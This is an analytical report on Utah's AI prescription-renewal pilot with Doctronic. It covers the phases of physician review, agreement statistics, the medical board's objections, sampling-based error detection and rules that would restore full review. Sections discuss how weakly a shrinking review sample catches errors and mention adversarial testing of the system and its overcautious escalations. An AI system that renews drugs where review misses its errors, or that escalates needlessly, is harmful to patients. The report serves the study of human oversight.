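Under its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic's software can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. It can't start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The list attached to the agreement has about 190 drugs, including blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or remotely. Each renewal costs the patient $4, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

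The software compares the photographed label with records of dispensed prescriptions in the Surescripts network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it sends the case to a physician licensed in Utah. It does the same with cases that fall outside its guidelines, contain conflicting information, involve possible complications from the drug, or exceed a complexity threshold that the agreement does not define. Patients and pharmacists can also send a case to a physician.

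If the software can't read the label or match the name on it, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support instead of referring the patient to a physician. This prevents a wrong renewal, but a patient with a smudged label and three tablets left still needs a prescription.

A dispensing record shows only what a pharmacy has handed over. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a full medical record may add: blood tests, blood-pressure readings, a new kidney disease, a recent pregnancy, or a specialist's decision to stop the drug. If the patient doesn't mention such a fact, the case looks routine and nothing prompts the software to escalate it.

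The Office conceded that missing information matters most in chronic disease, which the pilot treats, but advised against requiring access to the full record. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and pharmacists in most states can already extend some prescriptions from the dispensing history alone. The Office recommended that Doctronic instead urge patients to share their records or book a free remote appointment, and that it document why patients decline.

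According to the memorandum, the drug list leaves out medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the memorandum also proposes blood tests before Doctronic continues renewing apixaban and rivaroxaban, two blood thinners, or chlorthalidone, a diuretic. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and requiring some patients to visit a physician. Patients on blood thinners would have a visit after about 90 days and physician reviews twice a year after that. Those on long-term prednisone would have a visit after 60 days and then every quarter. Because these visits would happen whether or not the software flagged a problem, they could catch errors that it never escalates. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that one drug has since come off the list and that the requirements on medical records are stricter.

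### What each phase requires

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the prescription has gone out |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Published accounts of this plan differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in phase two. Dinsmore describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports that the software would decide without direct human oversight after 250 cases had been reviewed.

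The signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision in phase two and a sample of up to 10% in phase three. The Utah Department of Commerce's April letter to the state medical board, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), is consistent with this and places the phase-two review "soon after" the prescription. The Office's director can approve changes in writing, so the phase-two review could still become weaker, but Fierce Healthcare mentions no such change.

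Neither document sets a deadline for the review in phase two. If the review happens a month later, the patient may already have taken all of a 30-day supply.

Phase two also saves no physician time, because physicians read as many cases as before, but patients no longer wait for the physician. Physicians start to save time in phase three. If the software keeps escalating 28% of requests, as it did in its first five months, physicians will handle those 28 in every 100 and check four to seven of the other 72, so they will see about a third of all requests.

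The pilot has moved more slowly than its design might suggest. Tanner reports that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request in November 2026, which means the pilot had spent more than ten months in phase one. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. The last signature dates from October 2025, so the state has presumably either extended the agreement or counted the 12 months from the launch in January 2026.

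Reaching 250 patients may not be enough to end phase one. According to the April letter, the software must first show consistent safety. The agreement lists measures of this, such as how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no thresholds, so the state must use its judgement to decide when to move to phase two.

### Five months of reviews

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare report the results as percentages, which the table converts to counts per 1,000 requests.

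| What happened | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|
| **Software recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First physician agreed | 655 |
| First physician wanted more information, second accepted the renewal | 43 |
| Neither physician accepted the renewal | 22 |
| **Software escalated the request** | **280** |
| Physician agreed with escalating it | 193 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 87 |

First reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and a first or second reviewer agreed with 97%. The 97% figure is biased in the software's favor because a second physician reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, which could only raise the rate of agreement. The published procedure did not include a second check of the 91%, where a hurried reviewer might have missed a mistake.

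The first physicians' doubts also seem to have had some basis. Second physicians accepted about two-thirds of the questioned renewals, well below the 91% of all renewals that first physicians accepted. If first physicians had questioned renewals at random, the combined acceptance rate would have been about 99%.

According to the slides for the medical board, reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. The published percentages can't confirm this because they measure agreement between two physicians only on questioned cases.

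All these reviewers worked for Doctronic, which benefits from high agreement. The state has begun an independent review. But independent physicians who read only the same record would also lack any information it leaves out.

The results contain no patient outcomes either. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between its software and physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, though the Office judged harm to typical users unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

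A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety. Doctronic has to report any harm it learns of, but the agreement describes no routine follow-up of patients to look for harm, and the only survey it mentions measures satisfaction. Someone whose blood pressure tablets have become too strong may faint months later without connecting it to a renewal.

The results also cover only the patients and drugs of those five months. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company hopes to add injectable drugs once the system has proved safe. Adding drugs would cause a distribution shift, because new drugs would bring new patients with different risks.

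Adam Oskowitz, another co-founder, said that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals where physicians found it too cautious. This could save up to 87 physician reviews per 1,000 requests. But a looser threshold would probably also automatically approve some of the 193 cases that did need a physician. If it approved 5% of them, about ten patients per 1,000 would get an automatic renewal they should not have had, and a 10% sample would include about one of these. In its data sheet, as quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomes the overcaution and writes that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

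### The medical board objects

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal requires a new clinical decision, in which a practitioner may adjust the dose, look for interactions and check that the drug still works. Without that decision, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

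The state refused the next day. It said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that it could change or cancel the pilot if the software missed its safety benchmarks. It also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. According to Fierce Healthcare, the state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

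The state's main answer holds only for phase one, because the later phases remove the review it relied on. Checking each renewal also does not fully address the board's concern about outdated treatment. Every 90-day renewal may be defensible, like each step in Liu and Liu's warfarin example, even if nobody asks whether the patient still needs the drug. Required visits address this problem better, but the Office's memorandum proposes drug-specific schedules for only a few medicines.

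But the board's description of ordinary practice may be too generous. According to the memorandum, covering clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, although national data are limited. It also cites an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to not taking medicines as prescribed. Some of these patients may have found renewal too slow or too expensive, so refusing or delaying a renewal also carries a risk.

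The fair comparison is therefore between patients who use the software and similar patients who renew prescriptions in the usual way, but the agreement doesn't provide for one. Even if the software's decisions always matched physicians' decisions, that would not show whether patients in the pilot miss fewer doses or end up in hospital less often.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in the first 250 requests, one per patient. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be about 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 requests.

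If the reviewers miss 30% of serious errors, that limit rises to 1.7%. The software also escalates some requests, and those cases don't test its decisions to renew. With 28% escalated, the software recommends renewal for only 180 of the 250 patients. If physicians who miss 30% of serious errors find none in those 180 cases, the true rate could be as high as 2.4%.

There is even less evidence for any one drug, because 250 patients spread over about 190 drugs average 1.3 per drug. If 12 of the patients take a blood thinner and all 12 reviews are clean, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 22%. Dinsmore describes a version of phase one with 250 renewals for each drug class. The drug list has at least nine classes, so this version would take at least 2,250 reviews. If they were all clean, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 1.2% in every class.

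Phase two could add much more evidence if physicians review every case. If the reviewers are perfect and find no serious error in either phase, full review in phase two brings the total to 1,250 clean cases and lowers the limit to 0.24%. Reviewing only a 10% sample in phase two would bring the total to 350 clean cases, and the limit would be 0.86%.

A small sample can also miss errors that have already happened. The table assumes 1,000 renewals, of which five contain a serious error.

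| Physicians review | Errors they miss when they look | Errors found, on average | Chance of finding none |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 30% | 3.5 | 0.2% |
| A random 100 | None | 0.5 | 59% |
| A random 100 | 30% | 0.35 | 70% |
| A random 50 | None | 0.25 | 77% |
| A random 50 | 30% | 0.18 | 84% |

For the second row, each error has a 90% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance of missing all five is 0.9^5, or about 59%. A company in phase three could report no errors for a month in which five patients received dangerous renewals.

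Random samples are still worth keeping because they can reveal errors in cases the software classifies as easy. They work better alongside full review of the riskiest drugs. If blood thinners account for 50 of 1,000 renewals, reviewing all of them adds about 45 cases to a 10% sample.

Doctronic also plans to have a language model check every conversation. Physicians could use the model's warnings to find suspicious cases, but it may miss the same errors as the model it checks, so physicians also need to review a sample of the cases without warnings.

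### When full review should return

The agreement has no rule for returning to an earlier phase. The Office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it doesn't have to restore full review, however many errors occur. An error limit set in advance would be safer, because a company that has already reduced its physician hours has a reason to treat each error as an exception.

Suppose the software renews 1,000 prescriptions a month, and physicians check a random 100 and catch every error in that sample. Serious errors normally occur in 0.5% of renewals. A new group of patients then raises the rate to 2%.

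| Full review returns if the monthly sample contains | False alarms at the normal rate | Average time to detect the rise | Serious errors in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more errors | One in 11 months | 1.7 months | 34 |
| Three or more errors | One in 71 months | 3.1 months | 62 |

The lower limit seems preferable here. A false alarm costs physicians some extra work about once a year, while the higher limit lets 28 more serious errors through. But 34 errors are already a lot, so the sample should not be the only alarm. Other events can also justify a return to full review:

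- **A serious error reaches a patient.** Physicians should again approve every renewal of that drug, and of similar drugs, until they know the cause.
- **The company changes the model, its guidelines or the drug list.** The clean record belongs to the earlier version, so the affected renewals should go back to phase one.
- **The share of escalated requests changes sharply.** A fall from 28% to 15% could mean that the software has improved, or that it has stopped recognising difficult cases.
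- **Pharmacists or patients ask for a physician more often.** They may know something that is missing from the software's record.
- **Reviewers miss too many planted errors.** A clean sample then no longer shows that the renewals are sound.

The second event may be the easiest to overlook. TechTarget cites a commentary by Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, who warns of "scope creep." Once a health system has accepted a tool, she warns, the vendor may make substantial changes to it with less scrutiny than it first received.

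Utah already receives much of the necessary information. Doctronic's monthly reports must include approvals, denials and rates of agreement with physicians, and from phase two the company must also track how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. The state would need to set an acceptable range for each measure and specify what happens when a result falls outside it.

Restoring review also requires physicians who have time to do it. A return from phase three roughly triples the number of requests they see. With 10,000 requests a month and three minutes for each, their work would rise from about 165 hours a month to 500. Doctronic says in its proposal that it has more than 100 physicians in Utah, so each would work a little over three extra hours a month. A company with too few physicians would have to either let renewals go unchecked or make patients wait, and some would run out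 of medicine.

### More pilots with fewer reviews

Utah has begun to apply the same design to other kinds of care. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a one-year pilot in which software from Nolla Health prescribes topical acne treatments. Unlike Doctronic's software, it can issue a first prescription. It chooses from treatments the company has approved in advance, using images of the face and structured questions, and it does not treat severe acne.

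A physician approves each of the software's prescriptions for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. If no serious errors occurred in the first 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, or 0.5% if none occurred in all 600.

These numbers are smaller than Doctronic's, but review is daily, whereas Doctronic's agreement sets no deadline for it. A patient can also usually stop using an unsuitable cream before it does lasting damage. The greater danger may be a wrong diagnosis, since a clinician may not have examined the skin. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but this figure, like Doctronic's, doesn't measure patient outcomes.

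ASCO AI in Oncology lists two further pilots that had not started by early October. Software from August AI will renew routine prescriptions, and software from Expect Fitness will design pelvic-floor exercise plans for women. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that all three new pilots could eventually run without human review. The state has also approved a pilot with Legion Health to renew prescriptions for mental-health medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce justifies the Legion Health pilot by citing a shortage of providers that leaves up to 500,000 residents without adequate behavioural healthcare.

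About 40 more proposals were awaiting evaluation when the state prepared its slides for the medical board. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that outside evaluators would take part in the expansion. These evaluators could make the results more credible, especially if they choose the cases for review and follow patients afterwards instead of checking a company's own figures.

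### What the rules require

Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that Utah can suspend its own rules for a pilot but not federal ones. She asks whether Nolla Health's software is a medical device that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and whether federal law lets software prescribe. Doctronic's agreement also leaves federal law in force. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

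The later phases make the federal question harder. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in 2016, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that the software supports a health professional, who can independently review the basis for its recommendations. In phase one a physician can at least do this before the patient gets the drug, but in phase two the review comes too late to inform the decision.

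The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the makers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, and on the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires makers to design a system so that people can understand its limits, notice faults, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These organisations must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

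Neither article specifies how many of a clinical system's decisions a person must check. Article 14 requires human confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, normally by two people. A European version of phase three might therefore be lawful if the remaining supervision was effective. However, Article 26 comes closer than Utah's agreement to a rule for returning to an earlier stage.

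The Act as passed in 2024 applies these duties to AI medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to as late as 2 August 2028. Either way, the duties do not yet bind the makers and users of such devices in December 2026.

Utah's own draft bill is stricter, because the reviews in phases two and three would not meet its definition of "meaningful".

Rules on responsibility also affect how carefully people supervise. Under Doctronic's agreement, Utah's licensing division will not discipline a physician just for being the named prescriber on a renewal that relied on the software, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be liable for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Office's memorandum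 called for removing the malpractice clause and lifting the damages limit for renewals in the pilot, and the state's slides list clearer liability terms among the changes made since.

Under the American Medical Association's 2023 principles on AI, a person should intervene at defined points in a clinical decision, and a physician should exercise judgement earlier when the possible harm is greater. By that standard, physicians could reduce their review for a skin cream well before they do so for a blood thinner. Doctronic's list contains both, and the agreement takes them through the three phases together, apart from the extra checks that the Office proposed in May.
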